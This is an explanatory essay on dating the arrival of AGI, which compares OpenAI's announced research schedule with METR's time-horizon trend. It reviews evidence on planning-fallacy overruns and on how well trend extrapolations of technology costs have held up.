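# Project schedules and capability trends as reference classes for AGI forecasts

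## Two ways to date the arrival of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people do. Forecasters estimate when such a system will arrive using surveys of experts, prediction markets, estimates of computing power and charts of test results. A date can come from a plan, in which a team says when it will deliver a defined system, or from a trend, in which a forecaster extends a curve measured across the whole field to some level. Because large projects often run late, many people lengthen AGI forecasts, whether the date came from a plan or a trend.

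OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, laid out the company's schedule on a livestream in October 2025. The Decoder reported that OpenAI wanted a system with the skills of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher, able to run its own research projects, by March 2028.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, timed skilled people on software tasks and gave AI models the same tasks. They measured each task's length by how long it took people, and found that the length of task the best models complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the trend continues, that length will reach one month sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

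The early end of METR's range falls within months of OpenAI's date, but the two dates are different kinds of claims. OpenAI's date is a promise about its own work. Whether OpenAI meets it depends on how the company allocates its staff, money and computers, and OpenAI can also postpone the date or drop it. METR has not undertaken to build anything. Its date comes from extrapolating a measured quantity to which every developer contributes, so if one company falls behind, a rival's model can supply the next point on the chart. METR's date will be wrong if the trend changes, or if the measured quantity turns out to matter less than people thought.

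People's wording is a poor guide to which kind of date they are giving. The Information, a technology news outlet, called Pachocki's statement a "very specific prediction". In June 2026 Pachocki and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a softer version. Their *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) described an "internal belief" about how much of the company's research AI might be doing alongside its own staff by March 2028. By September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described the company as "making strong progress" towards building the automated researcher by March 2028. In all three cases the date is for work that the speakers themselves direct. A useful test for telling the two kinds of date apart is to ask whose delay would make the date wrong.

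### Plans and the outside view

Suppose a builder adds up the days needed for a new kitchen's cabinets, tiling and plumbing, and estimates six weeks. She is taking the *inside view*, which means predicting from the details of the case itself. A neighbour learns that the last twenty kitchens on the street typically took ten weeks, so he predicts ten weeks. He is taking the *outside view*, which means predicting from how similar cases turned out. The twenty kitchens are his *reference class*, the set of past cases whose outcomes a forecaster uses to predict a new one.

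The builder may have fitted half of those kitchens herself. If she knows they ran over and still says six weeks, she is showing the *planning fallacy*, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know similar work ran late.

The neighbour can use the earlier kitchens on his street to correct a builder's quote. Suppose those kitchens were also quoted at six weeks but took ten. He would then multiply the new quote by ten sixths. The same correction extends OpenAI's schedule from 29 months, October 2025 to March 2028, to about 48, which puts the automated researcher in October 2029. That date isn't a credible forecast, because the ratio comes from made-up kitchens, but the calculation shows that the method needs a start date, a planned finish date, and a set of completed projects that resemble the new one.

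### Trends and what they measure

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The best score on Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a well-known multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American policy research organisation RAND. Plotting the best score from any developer by date gives a *capability trend*. This one can't rise much further because the best scores are already near the top of the test, where human experts score about 90%.

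METR's way round the problem was to measure in time instead of marks. A *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. OpenAI's model o3, for example, had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025. Kwa and colleagues derived such figures from 170 tasks. One that takes a person three seconds is to pick out the shell script from four file names. One of 56 minutes is to convert data into a new format after working out the rules from examples, and one of eight hours is to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster, with a thirtyfold gain as the aim. Each model tried each task about eight times, and the researchers then fitted a curve to its results:

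*p* = σ(β · (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes people, averaged over the successful human attempts. The logistic function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the difference of logarithms is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 80%, and it was four to six times shorter.

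A horizon of 110 minutes refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and it does not mean that the model can do every task of that length. The time depends on who does the task. On a small set of METR's own coding tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's chart tracks benchmark performance and badly overstates what AI can do in the messier work inside companies. Kwa and colleagues had themselves found that models do worse on messier tasks of the same length, though the rate of improvement on those tasks looked much the same.

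A month of work is 167 hours, about 91 times o3's 110-minute time horizon, or six and a half doublings. At roughly seven months per doubling, models would reach that horizon a little under four years after o3's release in April 2025, around the turn of 2029. This estimate doesn't depend on any team's schedule. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's series in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the best models could by then finish tasks of about a working week.

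The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, so the series can continue when models approach the maximum score on one benchmark. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Both figures come secondhand from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

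The measurements on either scale don't determine what level counts as AGI, so someone has to choose a threshold, such as a month-long task or some number of ECI points.

### Which AGI?

Dating the arrival of AGI would be easier if everyone meant the same thing by the term. Sarma and colleagues list eight meanings in current use. Language models drafted most of their text, which the human authors then checked. It compiles other people's work and adds no new evidence, but it is still a useful classification of what forecasts could be targeting.

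| Target | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Economic task completion | AI does most economically valuable work at or above human level |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | AI can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | AI matches or beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Cognitive equivalence | AI matches a well-educated adult across the core domains of human cognition |
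| Autonomous goal-pursuit | AI forms and pursues complex goals without people specifying the methods |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI automates all or nearly all of AI research and development |
| Scientific research automation | AI does novel research at expert level, from hypothesis to experiment |
| Transformative AI | AI changes the economy or society as much as the Industrial Revolution did |

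OpenAI's automated researcher is closest to recursive self-improvement. METR's month-long software task matches none of the rows, so anyone who uses METR's chart to date AGI is adding an inference of their own.

The same term can be defined in different ways. Sarma and colleagues define HLMI in one place as machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person, and in another as machines that outperform humans at every task, which is a much higher bar. Small changes in a question can also move the answer further than any correction for late projects is likely to. The kitchen calculation moved OpenAI's date by nineteen months, whereas in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for an even chance was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap may be real, since full automation requires firms to use the machines once they exist.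 But Sarma and colleagues also treat the gap as an effect of wording, and it is hard to believe that many researchers, on reflection, expect seven decades to pass between machines that outperform people at every task and machines that hold every job.

To keep such dates apart, Sarma and colleagues separate three stages:

- *Capability existence*: a system with the capability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that developed it.
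- *Operational deployment*: widely used products and workflows include the capability, but its broad effects have yet to appear.
- *Societal transformation onset*: AI begins to have measurable effects, at a significant scale, on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

A computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major impact on labour until 2045 can both be right, because the computer scientist is usually talking about capability and the economist is talking about transformation.

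It is uncertain how long the gaps last. American factories began adopting electricity two to four decades before productivity gains appeared across the sector. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable AI system might speed up its own deployment.

OpenAI's published goals cover all three stages. Altman and Pachocki list an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy, and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. Only the automated researcher, which is a capability goal, has a target month. METR's chart also tracks capability, but with a small lag, because METR plots each model on the date its developer announced it, and the model exists inside the company before then.

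Someone who has seen many projects finish late might hear that AGI is due in 2028 and add a few years. If the date came from OpenAI's schedule, the reasoning is easy to follow, because there is a team, a planned finish and a history of other teams that missed theirs. If it came from METR's trend line, it is less clear what would be running late, or what to multiply by the neighbour's ten sixths. A sceptic could reply that AI forecasts also have a poor record. Sarma and colleagues cite an older finding, from a limited set of predictions, that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they are asked. It remains an open question whether the tendency of plans to run late is a reason to move every AGI date later, or only the dates that come from plans.

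## Why project schedules overrun, and by how much

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked the members to write down privately how long they would need to finish a draft. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recalls that the answers ranged from a year and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how long other teams had taken from the same point. About 40% of the teams Fox could think of had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Fox rated Kahneman's team slightly below average.

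The team carried on anyway. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes another version of the story, in which the forecast "was quietly dropped from active debate". The team finished eight years later, and the textbook never went into use. Against a two-year plan, the *overrun factor* (actual duration divided by planned duration) was four. Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's range and the outcome "surely a fluke", and Fox was working from memory. But Fox had also written down an estimate of about two years, and he connected it with the other teams' histories only when Kahneman asked.

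In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) argued that planners make such mistakes because they rely mostly on evidence about the case itself, even when they know how similar cases turned out. This is called taking the inside view. They advised planners to ask how long such projects usually last, as well as what might go wrong with this one. They offered this as a suggestion because nobody had yet tested their procedures systematically.

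### Timing students

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested the idea on people's own work by telephoning 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in the final semester of their honours thesis course. Each student predicted when they would submit their thesis, when they would submit it if everything went as well as it possibly could, and when they would submit it if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates.

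The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5. About 30% finished by their best-estimate date. Even their worst-case estimates averaged only 48.6 days, although that shortfall was small enough that it could be due to chance, and fewer than half finished within their own worst case. Many students missed by only a few days, some were very late, and almost nobody was much too early.

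The same researchers ran several more studies of this kind.

| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Overrun factor | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 1.64 | 30% |
| Coursework due to be done within a week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 1.84 | 37% |
| Personal tasks, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.84 | 43% |
| School project, predicted while thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 1.18 | 44% |
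| One-hour computer tutorial | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.24 | 29% |

The averages understate the students' delays because they leave out unfinished theses. Four of the 37 were still unfinished two semesters later. Any overrun factor based on completed projects has the same bias. In the curriculum case, multiplying the plan by four would have given roughly the right date for the teams that finished, but would not have accounted for the 40% that gave up.

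Buehler and colleagues tested whether the students made optimistic predictions just to look diligent. They told some students that the study was about the accuracy of predictions, and those students were just as optimistic as the others. The students also seem to have believed their predictions. On average, they were 74% certain of finishing their coursework by the dates they gave, but only 37% of it was done by then.

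When coursework had an outside deadline, the students had 12.9 days on average to finish it. They predicted they would take 5.9 days and took 11.0. About 81% met the deadline, but only 39% finished by the time they had predicted. So it matters whether a date is the planner's own estimate or a deadline that someone else will enforce.

The predictions were still informative. For the theses, the correlation between predicted and actual time was 0.77, so the students who expected to take longest usually did. A good correction should keep that order, for example by multiplying every estimate by the same factor.

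### Overruns in large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, who researches large projects at Oxford, has assembled much of the evidence on construction overruns. Most of it concerns cost rather than time, though late projects are often expensive too. In *Survival of the Un-fittest* (2009), he compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Nine out of ten cost more than planned. After adjusting for inflation, the average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Estimates had not improved over the 70 years of data.

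Overruns vary widely around the average. For bridges and tunnels, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 62 percentage points, nearly twice the average overrun. The type of project matters even more. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) ranks 23 types by average cost overrun, from 1% for solar farms to 233% for nuclear waste storage.

Software projects are more like AI research than tunnel projects are, but the figures for them are rougher. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) lists recommended additions to the budgets of British public projects, ranging from 10% to 200% for IT systems and from 4% to 51% for buildings. The IT range comes from an earlier review by the consultancy Mott MacDonald, which gave no distribution within the range, so a forecaster can't tell from it how often overruns reach 200%.

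*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) reports that IT cost overruns follow a power law. In a power law, the chance of an overrun larger than *x* is proportional to *x*^−α, where α is a fixed exponent. If α is 1 and one project in ten runs over by more than 100%, then one in twenty runs over by more than 200%, and one in forty by more than 400%. Larger overruns are rarer, but their probability falls much more slowly than under a bell curve. If α is 1 or lower, the average never settles as more projects are counted, because sooner or later a new extreme overrun raises it. There may therefore be no single number that forecasters can multiply software plans by. Percentiles, such as the overrun that four projects in five stay within, are safer.

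### Why plans come out short

People tend to plan for the case in which things go well. In one study, Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were plans for doing the work, and 3% were about what might go wrong. Estimating in a group doesn't seem to help. Christian Jarrett, writing for the British Psychological Society, describes later experiments by Buehler's team in which people became even more optimistic about finishing times when they estimated together.

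Some projects would run late even if planners were unbiased. A job planned for four weeks can finish a year late, but it can't finish more than four weeks early. So a planner who accurately names the single most likely duration will be late more often than not. If durations follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their natural logarithms follow a bell curve, and that bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.5, the planner will be late 69% of the time and the average job will take about 45% longer than planned. This can't fully explain the overruns in Flyvbjerg's transport projects, though. For nine in ten to run over for this reason alone, the distribution would have to be so wide that the average project cost nearly twelve times its estimate.

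Plans also consist of steps, most of which have to go right. Kahneman and Tversky's example was a building, which opens on time only if there are no late deliveries, no strikes and no unusual weather. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be high. If a project has 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of going to plan, the chance that all of them do is 0.95^20, or about 36%. People seem to judge this poorly. Planners may add some slack, but Kahneman and Tversky thought it was usually too little, because planners start from their original estimate and don't adjust it enough.

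People mostly don't treat past delays as a warning, though they should. In the thinking-aloud study, past problems made up about 1% of the students' thoughts. When Buehler and colleagues asked them to explain an earlier project that had run late, their reasons sounded more temporary and more specific to that project than those they gave for a friend's lateness. Someone who blames last year's delay on a broken laptop sees no reason to expect a delay this year.

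Buehler and colleagues then prompted students to use their past experience when making predictions. They gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks, and the computer recorded when each student finished. One group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished similar work. Their predictions were still a day too short on average, against 1.3 days for students who had no prompt. Another group also worked out the date on which they would finish if they behaved as usual, and described how that might happen. Their predictions were almost exactly right on average, but the typical prediction still missed by 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 without any prompt. The exercise had made more students too pessimistic, and their errors cancelled out those of students who were still too optimistic. An outside view can therefore correct the average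 of many forecasts without making individual forecasts much more accurate.

Some planners know that their cost estimates are too low. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi interviewed British officials, planners and consultants who had worked on large transport projects. One planner said that planners often know the real cost but find it hard to pass on, because a high figure makes national funding less likely. Flyvbjerg calls this *strategic misrepresentation* and thinks it explains the transport data better than honest optimism does. He argues that a profession making innocent mistakes would have learned from them in 70 years.

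The argument is weaker than it looks, because Buehler's students kept making the same mistake while knowing that their earlier work had run late, and transport planners may wait a decade to find out how a forecast turned out. The interviews are better evidence, since the planners admitted something that reflected badly on them. Flyvbjerg's earlier paper is also more accommodating than his later one. In it he considers optimism the better explanation where political pressure is low and misrepresentation the better one where it is high, and he expects both in large projects.

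Choosing among plans can produce overruns even when every planner is honest and unbiased. Suppose ten teams bid for a job that will take 100 weeks, and their estimates follow a bell curve centered on 100 with a standard deviation of 20 weeks. The lowest of the ten will average about 69 weeks, so if the client picks it, the job will take about 45% longer than the winner promised. At least one of the ten bids will be too low more than 99.9% of the time, so nearly every job awarded this way will run over. Flyvbjerg makes a related point about projects competing for public money, where funders choose the ones that look best on paper. He says promoters deliberately make them look good, but the bidding example shows that even if nine projects in ten overran, that wouldn't by itself prove that anyone had lied.

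### Correcting a plan with past projects

Reference class forecasting corrects a plan without explaining why plans fail. The forecaster finds a class of similar completed projects, works out the distribution of their overruns, and places the new project in that distribution. Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016) did this for the Hong Kong government in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects*.

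The reference class consisted of the 25 most recently completed major road projects that had cost more than HK$100 million, minus those started before 1993, when the government changed how it estimated risk. A broader class gives more data but a looser match, and sometimes no close match exists. No one has built a fleet of fusion power plants, so Britain's STEP fusion programme draws on fission plants, big physics facilities, space missions and transport projects, according to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026).

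Next they calculated each project's overrun as the difference between actual and estimated time, divided by the estimate. An overrun of 26% is the same as an overrun factor of 1.26. Percentages make unlike projects easier to compare. Kahneman and Tversky had already recommended them for new technologies, suspecting that planners' unrealism would vary less between fields than project costs would.

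Finally, they turned the distribution into an *uplift*, the percentage to add to a new plan for a chosen chance of staying within it. A government with many projects may accept an even chance that any one of them runs over, since savings on one can pay for another. For a single important project, it will usually want about an 80% chance of staying within the plan. The uplift also depends on how far the project has progressed.

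| Stage at which planners made the estimate | Extra time for a 50% chance | Extra time for an 80% chance | Extra cost for a 50% chance | Extra cost for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project broadly accepted | +26% | +75% | +13% | +44% |
| Money earmarked, design under way | +22% | +53% | +7% | +34% |
| Funding approved, ready for tenders | +8% | +26% | −1% | +14% |

A road that the government has broadly accepted and expects to finish in eight years has an even chance of being finished within 8 × 1.26, or about ten years. To be 80% sure, the government should allow 8 × 1.75, or fourteen years. The average overrun at this stage was 58%, more than twice the median, because a few projects ran extremely late. Multiplying by the average would give about twelve and a half years. All three estimates come from the same records, so anyone who corrects a plan for overruns should say which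 figure they used.

The uplifts shrink as projects become better defined. Once the government had approved the funding, the median cost estimate was about right. Schedules were still optimistic, and nine in ten projects were late.

To test the method, Flyvbjerg and colleagues left out one project at a time, calculated the uplift from the rest, and checked whether it would have covered the omitted project's cost. They had the data to do this for 18 projects. The 50% uplift was enough for 9 of them and the 80% uplift for 14, or 78%, which is close to the intended shares of 50% and 80%. But all 18 were roads built for the same department in the same period, so the test can't show how well the uplifts would work for a different kind of project.

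Road projects in Hong Kong overran their schedules by 58% on average, compared with 38% for 863 other road projects in 34 countries. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. The standard deviation was 103 percentage points in Hong Kong and 85 abroad, so neither average is much use for predicting how late a particular road will be.

### Where the correction goes wrong

People often overestimate, rather than underestimate, how long very short tasks will take, such as jobs of a few minutes. The computer tutorial needed only an hour of work, but it isn't really an exception to this pattern, because the students were predicting the day they would finish and misjudged when they would get round to it. A correction that suits predictions of a calendar date may therefore be wrong for predictions of hours of work.

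Outsiders are less prone to the bias than planners, but they are not necessarily accurate. Buehler and colleagues showed other students the tutorial users' predictions, along with the users' reasoning, past record, or both. These observers mentioned past experience far more often than the users did. On average, the observers predicted 8.5 days, while the users predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. The observers overestimated, and their absolute errors were no smaller than the users'. Outsiders can also be too optimistic. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that online prediction markets, where people bet on future events, overestimate how often people achieve their own goals.

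Corrections can overshoot in large projects too. A British transport official told Flyvbjerg and colleagues that costs were now under control and that the allowance for optimism had become too high. In Hong Kong, government planners were already adding their own allowance for risk, and when Flyvbjerg and colleagues included it, they found signs that the early cost estimates were too pessimistic. A second correction would have made those estimates worse. A large reserve can also create the overrun it was supposed to cover, if managers spend the money because it is there.

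Critics also dispute the data behind Flyvbjerg's figures, partly over which estimate to measure from. Early estimates are made before the design is finished, and measuring from a later one can make planners look more accurate. The same Hong Kong roads had an average cost overrun of 11% measured from the first stage and −1% from the last. Flyvbjerg measures from the decision to build. In Britain, that is when the Department for Transport accepts or rejects a project, so his figures measure overruns against the estimate the department relied on. That seems the right starting point for judging whether to trust an announced plan.

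Another disagreement is over which projects get into the data. Flyvbjerg used every transport project for which he could obtain records, which isn't a random sample. His reply, repeated in the Hong Kong paper, is that badly run projects may also keep bad records, so the missing ones were probably worse and his figures are, if anything, too low. That is plausible, but disastrous projects could also be better documented because they attract auditors. The dispute is mostly about the size of the overruns, since the students' theses also ran late, and researchers had collected those predictions before anyone knew who would be late.

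### When to expect a late finish

The bias arises when planners predict their own work. Buehler's observers had the same information as the students doing the tutorial, but overestimated how long it would take. The planner also needs a specific deliverable, such as a submitted thesis or an open road, because otherwise the work can't be late. The completion date is less informative if the planner can change the deliverable. The Sydney Opera House opened in 1973, ten years after its original date, as a scaled-down version of the plan.

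Listing the steps of a project makes the forecast worse, because it draws attention to how the work will go right, while each step is another chance for a delay. When the students talked through their schedules for the week, they hardly mentioned interruptions. A long list can feel like careful planning, but the more detailed it is, the easier it is to forget that other people also had lists and still finished late.

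An incentive to name an early date makes underestimation worse. The students' results show that people underestimate without one, and Kahneman and Tversky noted that they do so even when they are penalized for it. But a team competing for money or approval has a reason not to correct an optimistic estimate, and the same may be true of an AI company announcing when its next system will be ready. Flyvbjerg thinks better forecasting methods won't help much where planners benefit from being wrong. He would make forecasters share the risk of their forecasts, and would consider criminal penalties for people who keep producing misleading ones.

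## How capability trends are extrapolated, and how the extrapolations err

A forecaster who extends a trend needs a series of past measurements and a rule for continuing it, but doesn't need to judge how long anyone's work will take. The usual rule is that the quantity will keep growing or shrinking by the same percentage every year. The best-known case is Moore's law, in which Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Steady percentage growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling covers the same distance, so the forecaster can extend it with a ruler. It is harder to know how far the real values are likely to stray from the line.

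### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled the cost of a technology as a *random walk with drift*. Let *y* be the natural logarithm of the cost. Each year it changes as follows:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*)

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and *n*(*t*) is a normally distributed random shock with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each year's change is added to the previous year's value, so a shock shifts every later value too.

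To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond averaged the last *m* yearly changes to estimate the drift, written μ̂, and added τ steps of that size to the latest value:

forecast = *y*(*t*) + μ̂τ

The average of *m* successive changes is just the last value minus the first, divided by *m*, so the years in between have no effect on the forecast line. They do help in estimating σ, which sets how much error to expect. The variance of the forecast error, meaning its standard deviation squared, is

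σ²(τ + τ²/*m*)

The first term comes from future shocks. The variances of independent shocks add up, so τ of them contribute σ²τ. The second term comes from error in the estimated drift. That error is an average of *m* past shocks, so its variance is σ²/*m*. The forecaster repeats it in each of the τ years, which multiplies the variance by τ². The two terms are equal when she forecasts as many years ahead as she has years of data. Further out, the drift term is larger.

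Solar panel prices show how large these errors get. Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes in *y*, the logarithm of the price, with a drift of −0.10 and a σ of 0.15. The forecast price ten years ahead is e^−1, or 37% of the starting price. The variance of the forecast error is 0.0225 × (10 + 100/33), or about 0.29, so the standard deviation is 0.54, which corresponds to a factor of e^0.54, or about 1.7, in the price. There is therefore roughly a two-in-three chance that the price ends up between 21% and 63% of where it started. With only five yearly changes, the typical error would be a factor of about 2.3.

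These errors are as likely to fall above the trend line as below it, because future shocks can speed progress up or slow it down, and the estimated drift is as likely to be too steep as too shallow. When a forecaster uses the trend to predict a date, the target is still as likely to arrive early as late, but the late misses are larger. Suppose a target is six and a half doublings away and each doubling takes 207 days, so the expected wait is 1,346 days. If progress is 20% faster, the target arrives 224 days early, whereas if it is 20% slower, the target arrives 336 days late.

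### Back-tests on other technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested their method by *hindcasting*, which means forecasting from a past date with only the data available then and comparing the forecast with what happened. They began with the cost records of 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each based on only six years of data. Technologies that improved faster also tended to improve more erratically.

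| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Typical yearly shock |
|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | 2% | factor of 1.02 |
| Solar panels | 10% | factor of 1.16 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 36% | factor of 1.5 |
| Transistors | 39% | factor of 1.3 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | factor of 2.3 |

The forecast errors grew with distance about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted because shocks came in streaks, and one year of unusually fast progress tended to follow another. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for streaks, the predicted errors matched the real ones. The adjustment matters for unlikely outcomes. With it, they gave a 5% chance that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, whereas the same data imply a chance of about 1% without it.

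The researchers found no significant bias in forecasts of up to 11 years. Further ahead, progress was slightly slower than predicted, though few of the records were long enough to test this. These results probably make trend extrapolation look slightly more accurate than it is, because the researchers used each technology's full record to decide which ones were improving. The 13 they dropped included crude oil and nuclear electricity, and the cost of nuclear electricity had been rising. A forecaster halfway through one of those records couldn't have known that the technology would fail to improve over the whole period.

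*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared rules for extrapolating the costs of 62 technologies. These included a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, and *Wright's law*, proposed by Theodore Wright in 1936, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' errors were highly correlated. A third formula, from the economist William Nordhaus, combined both laws and fitted past data well, but it forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from their comparison. They scored only the size of each error, so their results don't show whether progress was faster or slower than forecast.

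*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared structured surveys of experts with four statistical methods that extrapolated costs over time or over the amount of equipment installed. It checked forecasts made as of various past years against actual costs in 2019. According to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a European Commission research summary, the six technologies were nuclear electricity, solar panels, onshore and offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolysis cell. The statistical ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. But for five of the six technologies, the middle forecasts of both experts and models were too high, so progress was faster than predicted.

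Meng and colleagues think a change across the whole energy sector probably caused the bias, as new policies and market forces pushed costs down. That would also explain why the bias appears in their study but not in Farmer and Lafond's larger sample. All the forecasts were for the same year, and none looked more than ten years ahead. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, co-author Laura Diaz Anadon describes the technologies as correlated. Because all six benefited from the same boom, they don't provide six independent tests.

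People who expected the fall in solar costs to slow made much worse forecasts than people who extended the trend. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, a summary of research by Way, Ives and colleagues, reports that energy models assumed solar costs would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020. They fell by about 15% a year, while Farmer and Lafond's long-run trend was a fall of 10% a year. Experts have also been too optimistic about costs. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

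### METR's trend line

Kwa and colleagues used a simpler method for AI time horizons. They plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line by least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total squared distance from the points:

log *h* = α + β × (release date)

The doubling time is log 2 divided by the slope β. For models released between 2019 and early 2025, it was 207 days. To see how much this depended on the choice of tasks, the researchers drew 10,000 random samples from their task families, tasks and attempts, and refitted the line each time. In 95% of the samples, the doubling time was between 166 and 240 days. They trust the slope more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's score but barely changes the slope.

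That range understates the uncertainty about the future. It covers chance variation in the choice of tasks, but not the possibility that the trend will change or that the results won't carry over to real work. Kwa and colleagues say these two possibilities account for most of their uncertainty. Their method also assumes that one model's deviation from the trend line doesn't affect later values. Farmer and Lafond found that a random walk, in which each deviation carries over into every later value, gave better forecasts of technology costs, especially over short periods.

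In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and those of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to different software. The doubling time depends on which models the trend line includes and, for recent models, on the tasks.

| Models released since | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Growth per year at the newer rate |
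|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The first row starts at 196 days instead of the original 207 because the estimate had by then been updated to include models from later in 2025. METR didn't rerun the pre-2023 models on the new tasks, so both figures in that row use the same old scores for the early years.

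METR's estimate of the time horizon's doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days mainly because the test changed. On the new tasks, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the later ones made the trend line steeper. METR believes the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the rate of progress it measures depends partly on the tasks it chose.

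### One year of extrapolation

In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes on the newer tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later. At one doubling every 207 days, the horizon should have doubled 1.67 times by then, to about 3.2 hours. METR measured about 12 hours, which the trend line wouldn't have reached until March 2027, 13 months after the release of Opus 4.6.

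Some of the gap could come from changes in measurement. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR first reported a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its *regularization*, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following noise too closely, in March 2026. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. The new tasks may also have favoured Opus 4.6. If they raised its score as much as they raised GPT-5's, it would have scored about 7.7 hours on the old tasks, still more than twice the prediction.

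Choosing a shorter window would have helped, but not enough. Kwa and colleagues also reported a doubling time of 143 days for models from 2024 alone, which gives a prediction of a little over five hours. The 89-day doubling time gives about 15 hours, but METR calculated it using models released during the year in question, so nobody could have used it in February 2025. Growth from Sonnet to Opus averaged one doubling every 97 days.

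A miss this large may be less surprising than it looks. Farmer and Lafond found that a technology's yearly σ was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times its yearly rate of improvement in logarithms. A 207-day doubling is a rate of 1.22 a year, which would make σ about 0.95. With about six years of data, their formula gives a typical error of a factor of 2.7 over the 346 days. The actual miss was a factor of 3.8, and an error at least that large, in either direction, should happen nearly one time in five. This calculation is rough, and the relationship may not carry over to AI time horizons, because it comes from cost data and the horizons grew faster than any of the 53 technologies improved. Still, a miss in one year is weak evidence that the underlying trend has changed.

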